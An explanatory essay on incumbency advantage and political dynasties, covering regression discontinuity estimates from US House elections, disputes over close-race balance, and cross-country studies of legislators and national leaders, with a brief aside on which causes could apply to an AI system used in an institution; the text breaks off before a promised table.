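# Incumbency advantage and political dynasties: what the evidence shows about their causes, and which causes a deployed AI could share

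## What incumbency advantage and dynasties are, and how close elections measure them

An incumbent is a person or party that holds an elected office. Incumbency advantage is how much already holding the office raises a candidate's or party's chance of winning the next election, or its share of the vote. A political dynasty is a family in which a later member wins office after an earlier one. Political scientists often study the two together, because holding office may help the holder's relatives as well as the holder, and because both can be studied by comparing candidates who barely won an election with candidates who barely lost one.

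### Winning often is different from having an advantage

Members of the US House of Representatives usually win when they run again. Lee (2008), in *Randomized experiments from non-random selection in U.S. House elections*, found that the party holding a House seat kept it about 90% of the time between 1948 and 1998. The winner of a House race had roughly an 80% chance of running in the next election and winning it, compared with about 3% for the runner-up.

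Selection could produce a large gap, like the one between 80% and 3%, even if holding office gave no electoral advantage. Selection means that winners keep winning because of traits that they or their districts had anyway. For example, Democrats may win two elections in a row in a district because most of its voters are Democrats, and an unusually gifted campaigner may win both times because of that gift. *Assessing the External Validity of Election RD Estimates* (Hainmueller, Hall and Snyder, 2015) quotes the political scientist Robert Erikson, who made this point in 1971. Erikson wrote that a member who keeps winning where his party is weak may simply be a strong candidate, and that his being the incumbent may have little to do with it.

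The incumbency advantage is the difference between how a candidate or party does in the next election after winning the last one and how it would have done after losing. Nobody can observe the second result. A 90% re-election rate could occur with a big advantage, a small one or none, and if the seats are safe enough, it could occur even if holding office hurt a candidate's chances.

Incumbency advantage can be personal, belonging to the individual officeholder, or partisan, belonging to the party whoever its candidate is. *Estimating the incumbent-party advantage and the incumbency advantage in House elections* (Gelman, 2005) separates the two with a thought experiment. Even if a newcomer from the same party would do just as well as the sitting member, the party could still gain from having held the seat if voters prefer to stay with the party they had. Lee's estimate for the House, about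 8 percentage points of the vote, is the party's total gain from holding the seat, including whatever its sitting member adds by running again.

Dynasties raise the same problem of selection. A senator's daughter who wins a seat may owe it to her mother's years in the Senate, or to money, education or a taste for politics that the family had before her mother ran. The inherited incumbency advantage is the effect of one person's holding office on a relative's later chance of winning office. The phrase appears in the subtitle of Smith's (2018) book on Japan, *Dynasties and Democracy*. Smith follows the advantage of dynasty members from selection as a candidate to election and then promotion to the cabinet, so an heir may benefit well before the election.

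### What might cause the advantage

Several explanations have been proposed, and they can all be true at once. Name recognition means that voters pick a name they know, regardless of what they know about the candidate's record. Challenger deterrence means that strong rivals decline to run against a sitting officeholder, leaving weak ones to run instead. Office also brings resources, such as staff, public money and easier fundraising. It brings networks, or ties to people who can grant nominations, votes, jobs or access. And it can bring agenda control, the power to decide which options come up, in what order and when. Descamps, Marx and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Global Incumbency Advantage* that national leaders can sometimes even change the date of the next election.

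Selection is the alternative to all five. If it explained everything, an officeholder without fame, staff or contacts would do just as well at the next election. One possibility falls between selection and the five. Descamps and colleagues note that a strong incumbency effect may mean that voters reward competent leaders. Those leaders may have been competent before the election, but voters could see their competence at work only once they were in office. This advantage does come from holding office, but it is much less worrying than one that comes from a famous name or a full campaign account.

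### How a close election resembles an experiment

The ideal test would assign offices by lottery, and very close US House elections approximate this. Researchers study these elections with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced the method in 1960, when they compared students who narrowly reached the passing score for an award with students who narrowly missed it.

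Every regression discontinuity design needs a score, a cutoff and a treatment (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, 2019). In an election, the score is the candidate's vote margin, meaning their share of the vote minus the strongest opponent's, and the cutoff is zero. The treatment is holding the office, which goes to every candidate above zero and to none below. The researcher measures how much an outcome in the next election, such as the vote share or whether the candidate wins, jumps as the margin passes from just below zero to just above it.

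In symbols, let X be the margin, and let T equal 1 for winners and 0 for losers. Each candidate has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the result next time after a win, and Y(0), the result next time after a loss. The data contain only one of them for any candidate. The quantity of interest is the average difference at the cutoff:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = 0]

The design recovers this quantity if the averages of Y(1) and Y(0) each change smoothly as the margin passes through zero. This means that bare winners and bare losers must be alike in everything that affects the outcome except whether they took office.

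Candidates try hard to win, but they control only part of their vote. Lee divides the vote into a predictable part, which good candidates and campaigns can raise, and a chance part, which nobody controls and which includes things like the effect of weather on turnout. If chance has even a modest and smoothly spread influence on the final count, a given candidate is as likely to win very narrowly as to lose very narrowly, so narrow winners and narrow losers include the same mix of people.

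The argument fails if someone can control the vote count exactly. Lee imagines a party that knows the true tally and throws out its opponents' ballots only when it is about to lose. Its narrow wins would then include races it had really lost, and the comparison would be invalid. Less precise cheating does not invalidate the comparison, as long as some uncertainty about the final count remains.

A case from Turkey shows how raw averages can mislead about effects. Cattaneo and colleagues reanalyse Erik Meyersson's data on the 1994 mayoral elections to estimate how an Islamic party's victory affected the share of women aged 15 to 20 who had finished high school by 2000. Across all municipalities, the share was lower in those with an Islamic mayor. In close races it was higher where the Islamic party won, at about 15.5% compared with 12.6% where the party barely lost, in one version of the calculation.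 The raw comparison had mixed the mayor's effect with other differences between the towns that elected Islamic mayors and those that did not. The close-race estimate is noisy, and under Cattaneo and colleagues' preferred method its 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

### The regression, with an example

Researchers usually estimate the jump with a regression of this form, which Descamps and colleagues give as the standard one for incumbency:

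Y = a + bT + cX + dTX

The full version adds an error term for everything else that moves the result. Here is what each part means:

- Y is the outcome in the next election, and a is its expected value for a candidate who lost by a hair.
- b is the jump at the cutoff. It is the estimated incumbency advantage, and the rest of the equation exists to get it right.
- c is the slope for losers, that is, how much better a candidate does next time for each extra point of margin this time.
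- d is the difference in slope between winners and losers, so the slope for winners is c + d.

Suppose that Y is a party's vote share next time, in percent, and that the regression gives a = 46, b = 6, c = 0.4 and d = 0.1. These numbers are invented. They imply the following results:

| Margin this time (points) | Expected vote share next time (%, invented) |
|---|---|
| −20 | 38 |
| −5 | 44 |
| just below 0 | 46 |
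| just above 0 | 52 |
| +5 | 54.5 |
| +20 | 62 |

Comparing parties that won by 20 points with parties that lost by 20 would show a gap of 24 points, four times the 6-point jump at the cutoff. Most of that gap reflects the slopes, because parties that win big are popular where they win and stay popular. Even with margins of 5 points the gap is 10.5, so comparing averages in fairly close races isn't enough. The regression removes the effect of the slopes and leaves only the jump.

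Researchers must also choose how far from zero to go. A wider window includes more races, which makes the estimate less noisy, but straight lines may fit those races badly. Cattaneo and colleagues recommend choosing the width with a formula that balances these two errors, and giving more weight to the closest races. They advise against the older practice of fitting one elaborate curve through all the races on each side, because such curves tend to fit worst at their ends, including at the cutoff. Lee's 2008 estimates used such curves.

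### Checking that bare winners and bare losers are alike

Nobody can test the central assumption directly, because it concerns outcomes that never happened. But if it holds, certain patterns should appear in the data.

The most important check is balance, which means that traits fixed before the election should not jump at the cutoff. Lee looked at how many elections Democratic House candidates had won earlier in their careers. Across all races, winners had an average of 3.8 past victories and losers had 0.3, which reflects selection. At the cutoff, his fitted averages were 1.22 and 1.18. The party's vote share in the previous election showed the same pattern. It was 68% for winners and 37% for losers across all races, but about 48% for both at the cutoff. This is fairly strong evidence of balance on the traits he measured, though Hainmueller and colleagues note that other researchers have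 challenged the assumption for House races.

Researchers also look for bunching, meaning suspiciously many narrow wins and few narrow losses, which would appear if candidates could tip a close count. Every race has one winner and one loser, so this check only works if the researcher follows one side, as Lee follows the Democrats. In the Turkish data, 100 municipalities fell within 2 points of the cutoff. The Islamic party won 53 of them and lost 47, about the even split expected by chance.

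Researchers can also test for a jump at other margins, where none should appear, or drop the closest races, where any manipulation would be concentrated, to see whether the estimate holds. Lee also checked whether winning appeared to affect the previous election, which it cannot do. The estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1.

### Instrumental variables

Researchers sometimes want to measure the effect of something other than winning, such as whether extra years in office help a politician's relatives. Years in office depend heavily on talent and on the district, so researchers isolate their effect with an instrumental variable, a source of near-chance variation in the cause. Suppose that a legislature draws lots for long and short terms. In this invented example, members who draw the long term serve 2 years more on average, and their relatives are 1 percentage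 point more likely to win office later. Dividing 1 by 2 gives an effect of half a percentage point per extra year. The calculation is valid only if the draw changes years in office and affects relatives in no other way. Economists call the second requirement the exclusion restriction. If drawing the long term also made members famous in itself, the estimate would wrongly attribute the effect of fame to the extra years. No statistical test can fully settle whether the restriction holds, so much of the argument over any such study is about whether it is believable. A narrow win can also serve as an instrument, since it adds years in office almost by chance.

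### Two limits of close elections

A regression discontinuity design measures the effect of office in close races, and most races aren't close. Hainmueller and colleagues found that only about 8% of elections to US statewide offices from 1946 to 2012 fell within a 2-point margin, and that covering half of them required a window of about 15 points. Theory gives little guidance on how large the advantage is in the other races. Incumbents in tight districts may work harder, which would make the advantage largest there. But in a safe district, a few extra points for the incumbent may turn a difficult race into a hopeless one and deter every good challenger. Of the 165 political scientists Hainmueller and colleagues surveyed, about 36% expected a larger advantage in less competitive districts, 31% a smaller one and 33% the same.

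They found that the advantage was no larger or smaller in races where the winner took as much as 57.5% of the vote. To find out, they looked for background variables that fully account for the link between a party's margin and its next result, apart from the effect of winning. They could check whether the variables did so separately among winners and among losers, and once that held, they could compare the two groups in less close races. The finding applies to American statewide offices and doesn't settle whether the same is true of landslide seats or other countries. Lee argues that his estimate is an average over all districts, not only those with close races, and gives more weight to districts that were more likely to have one, though a district that could never have had a close race counts for almost nothing.

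The other limit, which matters more for explaining the advantage, is that the design can show that office helps but not why. A candidate who barely wins gets the title, staff, donors, press coverage and perhaps a weaker opponent all at once, and the coefficient b combines their effects. It also reflects what happens to the losers, some of whom never run again. The causes are worth separating because only some of them could work for an officeholder that is not a person, such as an AI system in regular use inside an institution. Such a system might control resources or an agenda, but it has no relatives who could succeed it.

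To separate the causes, researchers look for places where one of them should be weak. *Political Dynasties and the Incumbency Advantage in Party-Centered Environments* (Fiva and Smith, 2018) studies Norway, where people vote for a party's fixed list of candidates. Fiva and Smith reason that name recognition should matter less there than where voters choose between individual candidates. If dynasties exist in Norway anyway, something other than name recognition is probably sustaining them.

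## Close elections to the US House

Lee's study of the House became a model for later work on close elections. It is also the study researchers have disputed most, because later checks found that narrow winners and losers in House races differ in ways chance should not produce.

### What a narrow win is worth to a party

Lee used House elections from 1946 to 1998 to compare how the Democrats did in districts two years after narrowly winning or losing them. He excluded pairs of elections separated by the redistricting each decade, which left 6,558 races. His fitted curves imply that the Democrats won the next election 61% of the time after a bare win and 25% of the time after a bare loss, so holding the seat raised their chance of winning by about 36 percentage points. It also raised their share of the next vote from 45.4% to 53.1%, a gain of 7.7 points with a standard error of 1.1.

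The raw gaps are much larger. Across all races, Democrats took about 70% of the vote where they had won the previous election and 35% where they had lost it. Less than a quarter of that 35-point gap remains at the cutoff, and the rest is due to selection.

An 8-point gain in vote share can raise the chance of winning by 36 points because these districts are close to evenly split. In districts where the last margin was under 5 points, the party's share in the next election had a standard deviation of about 11 points, so an 8-point shift moves many results across 50%. In a district where a party usually gets 70%, the same shift would change almost no results.

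Lee followed parties rather than candidates because about 88% of winners ran again, compared with 20% of runners-up. Even if a lottery had assigned the seats, the losers who ran again would be an unusual group, so comparing them with the winners would be misleading. Lee also estimated one effect for individual candidates that avoids this problem by counting everyone who didn't run again as not having won. By that measure, barely winning raised a candidate's chance of both running and winning next time by about 45 percentage points.

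### How the older estimates differ

Before Lee, political scientists mostly asked what a party gains when its sitting member runs again instead of a new candidate. Some measured how much members' votes rose the first time they ran as incumbents. Others measured how far a party's vote fell when its member retired. Andrew Gelman and Gary King replaced both methods in 1990 with a regression that uses all contested seats:

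V₂ = a + b₁P + b₂(P × R) + b₃V₁

- V₂ is the Democratic share of the vote in the next election, and V₁ is the share in the last one.
- P is 1 if the Democrats won the last election and −1 if the Republicans did.
- R is 1 if the winner runs again and 0 if the seat is open, meaning that no sitting member is running.
- b₂ is Gelman and King's incumbency advantage, the extra vote a party gets when its sitting member runs.

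Lee's regression omits R, so it measures the party's whole gain from holding the seat, regardless of who runs next. Gelman illustrated the difference in 2011 by imagining a House whose members could serve only one term. Lee's measure would still work there, but Gelman's own would be undefined because no incumbent would ever run.

The two approaches also depend on different assumptions. Gelman and King's estimate is right only if a member's decision to retire, after controlling for the last result, is unrelated to how well the party would do next time. That is hard to believe, since members choose whether to run and probably know their own prospects better than anyone. Lee assumes only that chance settles very close races, which researchers can partly check.

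### Are narrow winners and losers really alike?

Caughey and Sekhon (2011), in *Elections and the Regression Discontinuity Design*, ran that check on better data. They corrected errors in the House records, extended them to cover 1942 to 2008, and added campaign spending and the ratings *Congressional Quarterly* gave races before election day. They then looked at the 85 races with a margin under half a percentage point.

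The Democrats won 43 of these 85 elections and lost 42, about what chance would produce. But the party that already held the seat won 59 of them. A check for bunching in the Democrats' margins does not detect this, because each party won most of the close races for seats it already held and the two patterns cancel out. As a result, narrow winners and narrow losers had different histories, with Democrats already holding the seat in 58% of their narrow wins but only 19% of their narrow losses.

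Narrow winners and losers also differed in other ways. The candidate with clearly more political experience usually won, and so did the one with more money. *Congressional Quarterly* had favoured one side in 44 of the races, and that side won 31 of them. Lee missed these differences partly because he fitted curves to races of every margin, and the few closest races had little effect on the curves. When Caughey and Sekhon compared winners and losers within a narrow range of margins and moved that range towards the cutoff, the two groups became more alike until the margin reached about 1.5 points, and then rapidly less alike.

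This could bias Lee's estimate upwards. A party's seats tend to come under threat in years when the country swings against it. In 1994, a very good year for Republicans, all five of the closest races were in Democratic seats. If the incumbent party usually survives such races, many narrow Democratic wins will come in years that are bad for Democrats. The party would then do better next time because the swing had passed, and the estimate would wrongly include that recovery as an effect of holding the seat. Caughey and Sekhon concluded that the true party advantage could be a fraction of Lee's figure, though they noted that retirements among narrow survivors could bias Lee's figure downwards.

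They had no firm explanation for the pattern. They found few credible reports of organised fraud. In a random sample of 75 very close races, 35 went to a recount, which changed the winner in only three, all in the incumbent's favour. They suggested that experienced campaigns follow the vote as it comes in and make a last effort if needed, for instance by arranging lifts to the polls or persuading a judge to extend voting hours.

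In *On the Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design for Estimating Electoral Effects* (2015), Eggers, Fowler and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 20 sets of elections from ten countries, including the House before 1945, American state legislatures, British local councils and Mexican mayors. They repeated Lee's check of whether winning appeared to affect the previous election, and only the postwar House showed a consistent effect. The pattern did not appear where electorates are smaller or fraud is more common, as it should if incumbents could fix close results.

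Their data contain 41,124 races with margins of up to 10 points, but only 4,212 were within one point, and several countries had fewer than 150 of these. A modest imbalance in one of those countries could therefore have gone undetected. The pooled results, however, are precise enough to rule out all but a tiny average imbalance.

Eggers and colleagues also argue that campaigns can't predict results precisely enough to produce the House pattern through extra effort before the polls close. Incumbents would have to behave differently when heading for 49.9% of the vote than when heading for 49.7% or 50.1%. According to their model, that would require predicting the result to within about a quarter of a point. But the last polls in close House races in 2012 missed by about 2 points on average, and a survey of Democratic campaign workers that year found an average error of 8 points. This evidence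 deserves more weight than a few examples of lifts and late voting hours.

They concluded that the House result may be chance. Among 20 independent sets of elections, at least one would fall below the usual 5% significance level by chance 64% of the time. This explanation is possible but slightly strained, because the House result is well below 5%. *Much Ado About Nothing* (Erikson and Rader 2017) puts the probability of such bunching by chance at 0.004, and the probability of at least one result that extreme among 20 is only about 8%. The House was also where researchers first looked, so they did not pick it out of the 20 for looking odd.

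Erikson and Rader gave a better reason not to worry about these differences. In the same 85 races, they compared incumbent parties that barely won with those that barely lost. The winners had no more money or experience than the losers, and had not been rated more likely to win. The differences found earlier reflected which party already held the seat. With so few races, the comparison could miss moderate differences, and it can't detect advantages that nobody measured.

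They also estimated the advantage at 7.6 points using all races within 7 points, 7.9 without the suspect races closest to the cutoff, and 7.3 with only those races. Because they followed the incumbent party instead of the Democrats, narrow winners and narrow losers had both mostly faced a national swing against them, which removes much of the bias that Caughey and Sekhon feared. The cause of the 59 wins remains unsettled, but it barely affects the estimate. For the postwar House as a whole, the evidence suggests a party advantage of roughly 5 to 10 points.

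### The member's share and the party's share

Caughey and Sekhon's data can be used to roughly divide that advantage between the member and the party. From 1942 to 2008, Lee's method gives an advantage of about 9 points. When they separated the seats by who ran next, the incumbent party had an 11-point advantage where its member ran again and a 7.8-point disadvantage where the seat was open. The overall figure averages the two and is positive because open seats are fairly rare.

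Taken literally, this means that holding a seat hurts a party once its member leaves, but retirement patterns offer a less surprising explanation. About 20% of incumbents who barely survived an election retired at the next one, while none of the challengers who had barely beaten an incumbent did. If members tend to retire when they expect to lose, open seats will include many that the party was already likely to lose. The estimates would then understate the party's share of the advantage and overstate the member's.

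Term limits help with this problem because they force members out whether or not they expect to win. In 2014, Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall used them to separate the personal and partisan parts of the incumbency advantage in American state legislatures. When a limit removes a member, the next race shows how the party does when it holds the seat but has no incumbent running. Fowler and Hall found a positive personal advantage and a partisan advantage of about zero.

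In both the House and state results, therefore, the advantage belongs mainly to the person. But this "personal" advantage covers everything that is present when the member runs and absent when a new candidate does, including a familiar name, the member's own ability and the weakness of challengers willing to run against the member.

### Why the advantage shrank

An average over half a century does not show how the incumbency advantage rose and then fell. In *It's Nothing Personal* (2015), Jacobson tracked the personal advantage with three measures, including Gelman and King's. All three rose steeply from the 1950s to the 1980s and then fell unevenly. By 2014, the value of incumbency was only 3.0 to 3.7 points on these measures.

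Over the same years, voters became less loyal to their parties and then more loyal again. The share who backed their own party's House candidate fell by 16 percentage points between 1956 and 1980, then returned to its 1956 level of 90% by 2012. The clearest evidence is the share of voters who chose their party's presidential candidate but a House incumbent from the other party. It was about 5% in 1956, stayed above 14% from 1972 to 1992, and was 6% in 2012.

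House elections also became more national. In the 1970s, fewer than two-thirds of House voters voted in line with their opinion of the president, supporting his party's candidate if they approved of him and opposing that candidate if they didn't. By 2012, 91% did. When most people vote based on their opinion of the president, a member's local reputation can influence fewer votes.

Members in districts that leaned towards the other party suffered most. In every election from 1960 to 1992, more than 50 Democratic incumbents won in districts that were more Republican than the country. In 2014 only two did, along with three Republicans in Democratic-leaning districts. Jacobson also followed 17 Democrats who took Republican-leaning seats from Republicans in 2008; 16 ran again in 2010, and all lost.

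The correlation alone doesn't prove Jacobson's account, in which rising party loyalty shrank the incumbency advantage, but it is more convincing than the reverse, in which voters returned to their parties because incumbents had less to offer them. Party loyalty also rose in presidential and Senate voting, which is hard to explain by a change in House incumbents alone. If Jacobson is right, the advantage depends on voters who are willing to cross party lines. House members still had the title and the office in 2014, but these brought them far fewer votes than in the 1980s.

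### Safe seats with almost no advantage

FairVote's *81% of House seats are already decided* (2025) put the incumbency advantage in 2024 at 1.1 points, a record low in its series. Even so, 372 of the 383 incumbents in that year's general election (97%) won. FairVote, which campaigns for changes to the voting system, describes its measure only as how far incumbents perform above expectation. Its figure therefore can't be assumed to continue Jacobson's series or Lee's directly, though it points in the same direction as Jacobson's.

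Both figures can be true because a re-election rate also counts the wins that incumbents owe to safe seats. Here is an invented example with two members, in which results vary around the expected vote with a standard deviation of 5 points:

| Member (invented) | Party's normal vote (%) | Incumbency advantage (points) | Expected vote (%) | Chance of losing | Chance of losing without the advantage |
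|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a district leaning to the other party | 47 | 8 | 55 | 16% | 73% |
| In a safe district | 62 | 1 | 63 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The second member is much more likely to be re-elected than the first, even though the second's incumbency advantage is only an eighth as large. Incumbency saves the first member's career but makes almost no difference to the second's. If every House member were like the second, the re-election rate would be very high and the incumbency advantage would be almost zero.

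The real House has moved in that direction. FairVote reports that the average margin in 2024 was 27 points, which in a two-candidate race means winning about 63.5% to 36.5%. Taking 1.1 points away from such a winner would not change the result. 84% of seats had only one candidate or a margin of at least 10 points. Eighteen months before the next House election, in November 2026, FairVote had classed 352 of the 435 seats as safe for one party.

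Party loyalty helps to explain both changes. When voters stick to their party, fewer of them cross over to support an incumbent, so the advantage shrinks. The same loyalty makes more seats safe, because districts with a clear Republican or Democratic majority more reliably elect that party's candidate. Members in districts that favor the other party therefore lose or retire, and the incumbents who remain mostly represent places where their party would win anyway.

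Over the long run, the re-election rate has also barely changed with the incumbency advantage. The table below averages the rates in *Congressional Elections*, a set of historical tables from Brookings, a research institute in Washington. These rates count defeats in primaries as well as general elections, so the 2024 figure is 95.9% rather than 97%.

| Elections | Average share of incumbents seeking re-election who won (%) | Lowest year | Highest year |
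|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1968 | 91.5 | 86.6 (1964) | 96.8 (1968) |
| 1970–1988 | 93.7 | 87.7 (1974) | 98.3 (1988) |
| 1990–2008 | 94.7 | 88.3 (1992) | 98.3 (1998) |
| 2010–2024 | 92.9 | 85.4 (2010) | 96.9 (2016) |

The period averages stay within about 3 points of each other, even though the incumbency advantage rose and then fell by more than half. The swings within each period are much larger. The worst years for incumbents often came when voters turned against one party, as in 1974 and 2010.

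King, Ebanks and Katz (2024), in *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from a similar pattern. They used a statistical model to estimate the chance that a House winner who runs again will lose. They estimate that this chance has been high and roughly constant for more than two-thirds of a century, even as the incumbency advantage ranged from 2 to 10 points. They argue that different mixes of party loyalty, polarisation, district boundaries and incumbency advantage can produce the same risk of defeat. On this view, members had to worry about voters despite the large incumbency advantage of the 1980s, and they still do despite today's safe seats.

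The Brookings averages support the claim that there is little trend. Whether the risk is "high" depends on the standard. If every member faced a 7% chance of losing each election, someone who ran five more times would have a 30% chance of losing at least once, which is enough to worry about. But the risk varies widely. A member who wins by 27 points has little to fear from the other party, while a member in one of the 37 seats decided by less than 5 points in 2024 could easily lose. The average can therefore stay steady even if many members face almost no threat in the general election.

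## Incumbents outside the United States: advantage, no effect and disadvantage

American legislators gain an unusually large electoral advantage from holding office. In many other countries, a candidate who barely wins does no better at the next election than one who barely loses, and sometimes the winner's party does worse. Two studies from 2026 compare these effects across countries, one mainly for parties and national leaders and the other for individual members of parliament.

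### Parties gain in rich countries and often lose elsewhere

Descamps and colleagues began by collecting 94 earlier estimates from 58 studies in 29 countries, all based on close elections. Most are for local offices such as mayor, and the rest are for seats in national parliaments. The researchers averaged the estimates within each country first so that the many American studies would not dominate.

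In OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, barely winning raised a party's chance of winning the next election by 14 percentage points on average, while elsewhere it lowered that chance by 5 points. The average effect was 26 points in Western Europe and North America and −6 in Latin America. Even the 26-point average is below the 36 points Lee found for the US House.

There are exceptions among both OECD and non-OECD countries. Three studies of local offices in Argentina, which is not an OECD member, found an advantage, while two studies of parliamentary seats in South Korea, a member, found that winning hurt the party.

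### Candidates who do not run again

Party results are hard to compare across countries. In Brazil and Zambia politicians often switch parties, and in other places parties disappear after a few elections or leave some seats uncontested. *Cross-country comparison of the Incumbency Advantage* (De Magalhães and Hirvonen, 2026) therefore follows individuals, comparing narrow winners with runners-up in 38 national legislatures. It uses candidate records for 34 of them and published results for the other four.

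Following individual candidates creates a different problem, because many do not run again. Researchers usually count them as not having won, as Lee did. That makes sense for a runner-up who quits because she expects to lose again, since she would not have had that reason to quit if she had won. It makes less sense for a candidate who falls ill and would have left politics either way. Election records do not give candidates' reasons for not running again.

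De Magalhães and Hirvonen illustrate the problem with two imaginary countries, each with 100 narrow winners and 100 narrow losers. In the first, two winners and no losers run again, and both winners are re-elected. In the second, everyone runs again, and 51 winners and 49 losers are elected. The usual method gives an advantage of 2 points in both countries. But if the other 98 winners in the first country left for reasons unrelated to their chances of winning, holding office guaranteed re-election to everyone who wanted it, and the true advantage there was 100 points.

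Their solution is to calculate a range. Let α be the share of candidates who would have left whatever the result. Winning makes no difference to whether these candidates win next time, so:

measured effect = (1 − α) × advantage among everyone else

If α is zero, the measured effect is the advantage. At the other extreme, every narrow winner who didn't run again left for unrelated reasons. In that case 1 − α equals the share of narrow winners who ran, and dividing the measured effect by that share gives the other end of the range. (Where runners-up run again more often than winners, the calculation uses their share instead.)

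In the United States from 1976 to 2018, barely winning raised a candidate's chance of both running and winning next time by 0.41, or 41 percentage points. About 69% of narrow winners ran again, so at most 31% can have left for unrelated reasons. The advantage is therefore between 0.41 and 0.41/0.69 = 0.59. The same calculation gives very different results for Brazil and Malawi:

| Legislature | Effect of winning on running and winning next time | Share of narrow winners who ran again | Other end of the range |
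|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1976–2018 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.41/0.69 = 0.59 |
| Brazil, 1998–2018 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.31/0.74 = 0.42 |
| Malawi, 1994–2014 | −0.01 | 0.60 | −0.01/0.60 = −0.02 |

The division can make an effect larger but can't change its sign. The estimate for Malawi stays close to zero whatever one assumes about why people left. The ranges don't include sampling error, which adds further uncertainty.

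These figures compare a winner with the same person as a loser. "Incumbency advantage" can also mean the edge that a sitting member has over the current challenger. Measuring that edge requires a guess about how the runners-up who gave up would have done if they had run:

- If they would all have lost, the answer for the United States is again 0.59.
- If they would all have won, it falls to 0.12. Barely winning raised the chance of running again by 0.33, and (0.41 − 0.33)/0.69 = 0.12.

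For Brazil the second assumption gives −0.22, because winning an election there raised the chance of running again by 0.47, more than it raised the chance of winning the next one. De Magalhães and Hirvonen distrust this lower figure for good reason, since in a single-seat district the last election's winner and runner-up can't both win the next one.

A milder assumption is that the runners-up who did not run again would have won as often as the more successful of the two groups that did. Under this assumption, the estimated advantage is 0.22 in the United States and only 0.05 in Brazil. Much of the Brazilian advantage may therefore come from losers not running again.

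### Legislators in 38 countries

De Magalhães and Hirvonen compare countries using the estimate that assumes as many unrelated departures as possible, because it is the same under both meanings of the advantage. The estimate is highest in the United States, at about 0.6, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.51, though the gap between them could easily be due to chance. It is 0.43 in Brazil, about 0.35 in Canada and Germany, and 0.33 in Norway, where people vote for party lists. The study found no sign that the type of electoral system matters.

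Many of the estimates are close to zero. Those for Ghana, Jamaica and Botswana are between 0.11 and 0.12, and those for Malawi, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Uganda are slightly negative. All seven are too uncertain to rule out zero. Members of these parliaments also have a title, a seat and some public attention, so these alone don't guarantee an advantage.

The clearest case of a disadvantage for legislators is India in the 1990s. Using results that Leigh Linden published in 2004, De Magalhães and Hirvonen put the advantage of Indian members of parliament at 0.15 in 1980–89 and −0.25 in 1991–99. Without the adjustment for unrelated departures, the figures are 0.06 and −0.15. Descamps and colleagues include a study of Indian state legislatures that found a similar change, with no clear effect from 1975 to 1991 and a disadvantage from 1991 to 2003. De Magalhães and Hirvonen's own estimate for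 the national parliament over 1989–2019 is −0.08, not clearly different from zero.

Nobody has firmly established what changed. De Magalhães and Hirvonen point to research linking the broadcast of two Hindu epics on state television in the late 1980s to the rise of Hindu nationalism and a shift in party loyalties. The timing fits, but a shift between parties would better explain why some incumbents lost their seats than why holding a seat became a handicap in itself.

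In Ghana and Brazil, similar shares of members fail to return, and narrow winners who run again keep their seats at nearly the same rate. But half of Ghana's runners-up run again, while far fewer of Brazil's do. A narrow defeat therefore hurts a Brazilian candidate's prospects much more than a Ghanaian's, and the estimated incumbency advantage is about four times as large in Brazil.

### Why office can hurt

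Incumbents may be at a disadvantage because voters dislike their records. In Indian state elections, the disadvantage was larger in states with lower incomes, higher unemployment and worse public services. This can't be the whole explanation, because voters could also reward good records, and the rewards and punishments might cancel out on average. For the disadvantage to last, voters must have a reason to expect the incumbent to be worse than the alternative, or politicians must have a reason to behave worse once they are in office.

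Descamps and colleagues describe how corruption could put incumbents at a lasting disadvantage. Voters who believe that most politicians are dishonest may vote against whoever is in power, because building a network for taking bribes takes time and removing officeholders quickly limits how much they can steal. But politicians who expect to lose soon have more reason to steal while they can, and honest people have less reason to run. This confirms the voters' low opinion of politicians, so they keep voting incumbents out.

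Marko Klašnja and Rocío Titiunik offered a different explanation in 2017. They studied Brazilian mayoral elections from 1996 to 2012 and found that winning the mayor's office hurt the party at the next election, which they attributed to the combination of term limits and weak parties. A mayor in the last permitted term can't be rewarded with reelection. If the party were strong, the mayor might still work hard to protect its reputation and keep its support. A mayor with loose ties to the party has little reason to do so, and that neglect hurts the party's next candidate.

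If this explanation is right, the party should lose more than the politician, and the evidence on individual mayors partly fits. Descamps and colleagues list three estimates for individual mayors. Two show no clear effect and one shows a disadvantage. Klašnja and Titiunik also found that winning hurt mayors' parties in Colombia, Mexico and Peru but helped them in Chile, so the pattern extends beyond Brazil but not to all of Latin America.

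In some countries, incumbents may lack an advantage because voters can easily replace them. In Japan before the mid-1990s, several candidates from one party often competed in the same district. Kenichi Ariga found no incumbency advantage there, and argued that this was because voters who were unhappy with a member could switch to a party colleague with similar views. An American voter with the same complaint would usually have to support the other party in the general election.

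### Income and corruption are only correlated with the advantage

Both 2026 studies find larger incumbency advantages in countries that are richer, more democratic and less corrupt. Across the 18 countries with party estimates in Descamps and colleagues' collection, the advantage has a correlation of 0.60 with income per person and −0.74 with corruption. De Magalhães and Hirvonen find weaker correlations for individual legislators, 0.41 with income and −0.45 with corruption, so income accounts for only about a sixth of the variation between countries in the legislators' advantage.

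These are correlations across a few dozen countries at most, and they don't show that growth or cleaner government would make incumbents safer. Rich countries also tend to be democratic and to have little corruption, so the data can hardly separate the effects of the three. When Descamps and colleagues put all their measures into one regression, none had a clear effect. In De Magalhães and Hirvonen's fullest regression, more corruption goes with a larger advantage, the reverse of the simple correlation. They attribute this to the overlap between the measures. Some countries also don't fit the pattern: Brazil has high corruption and a large advantage, while South Korea has high income and no advantage.

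### How national leaders stay in power

National leaders can sometimes move the next election, so the usual focus on who wins it may miss their main way of keeping power. After 39% of the national elections that Descamps and colleagues studied, the next election took place more than six months before or after the term was due to end, or never happened.

They therefore checked who was in power six months after the term should have ended. For the US presidential election of November 2008, for example, they checked who was president in May 2013. They did this for 2,709 presidential and parliamentary elections held since 1945 and compared narrow winners with narrow runners-up. In parliamentary elections, they counted the party with the most seats as being in power.

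Barely winning raised a party's chance of being in power at that point by about 10 percentage points, making it just over a quarter higher than the runner-up's. The estimate is uncertain and significant only at the 10% level. Three years later the gap was below 5 points and could easily have been due to chance, and a year after that it was about zero.

The worldwide average combines very different results. The table compares the effect on holding power with the effect on winning the next election, whenever it was held.

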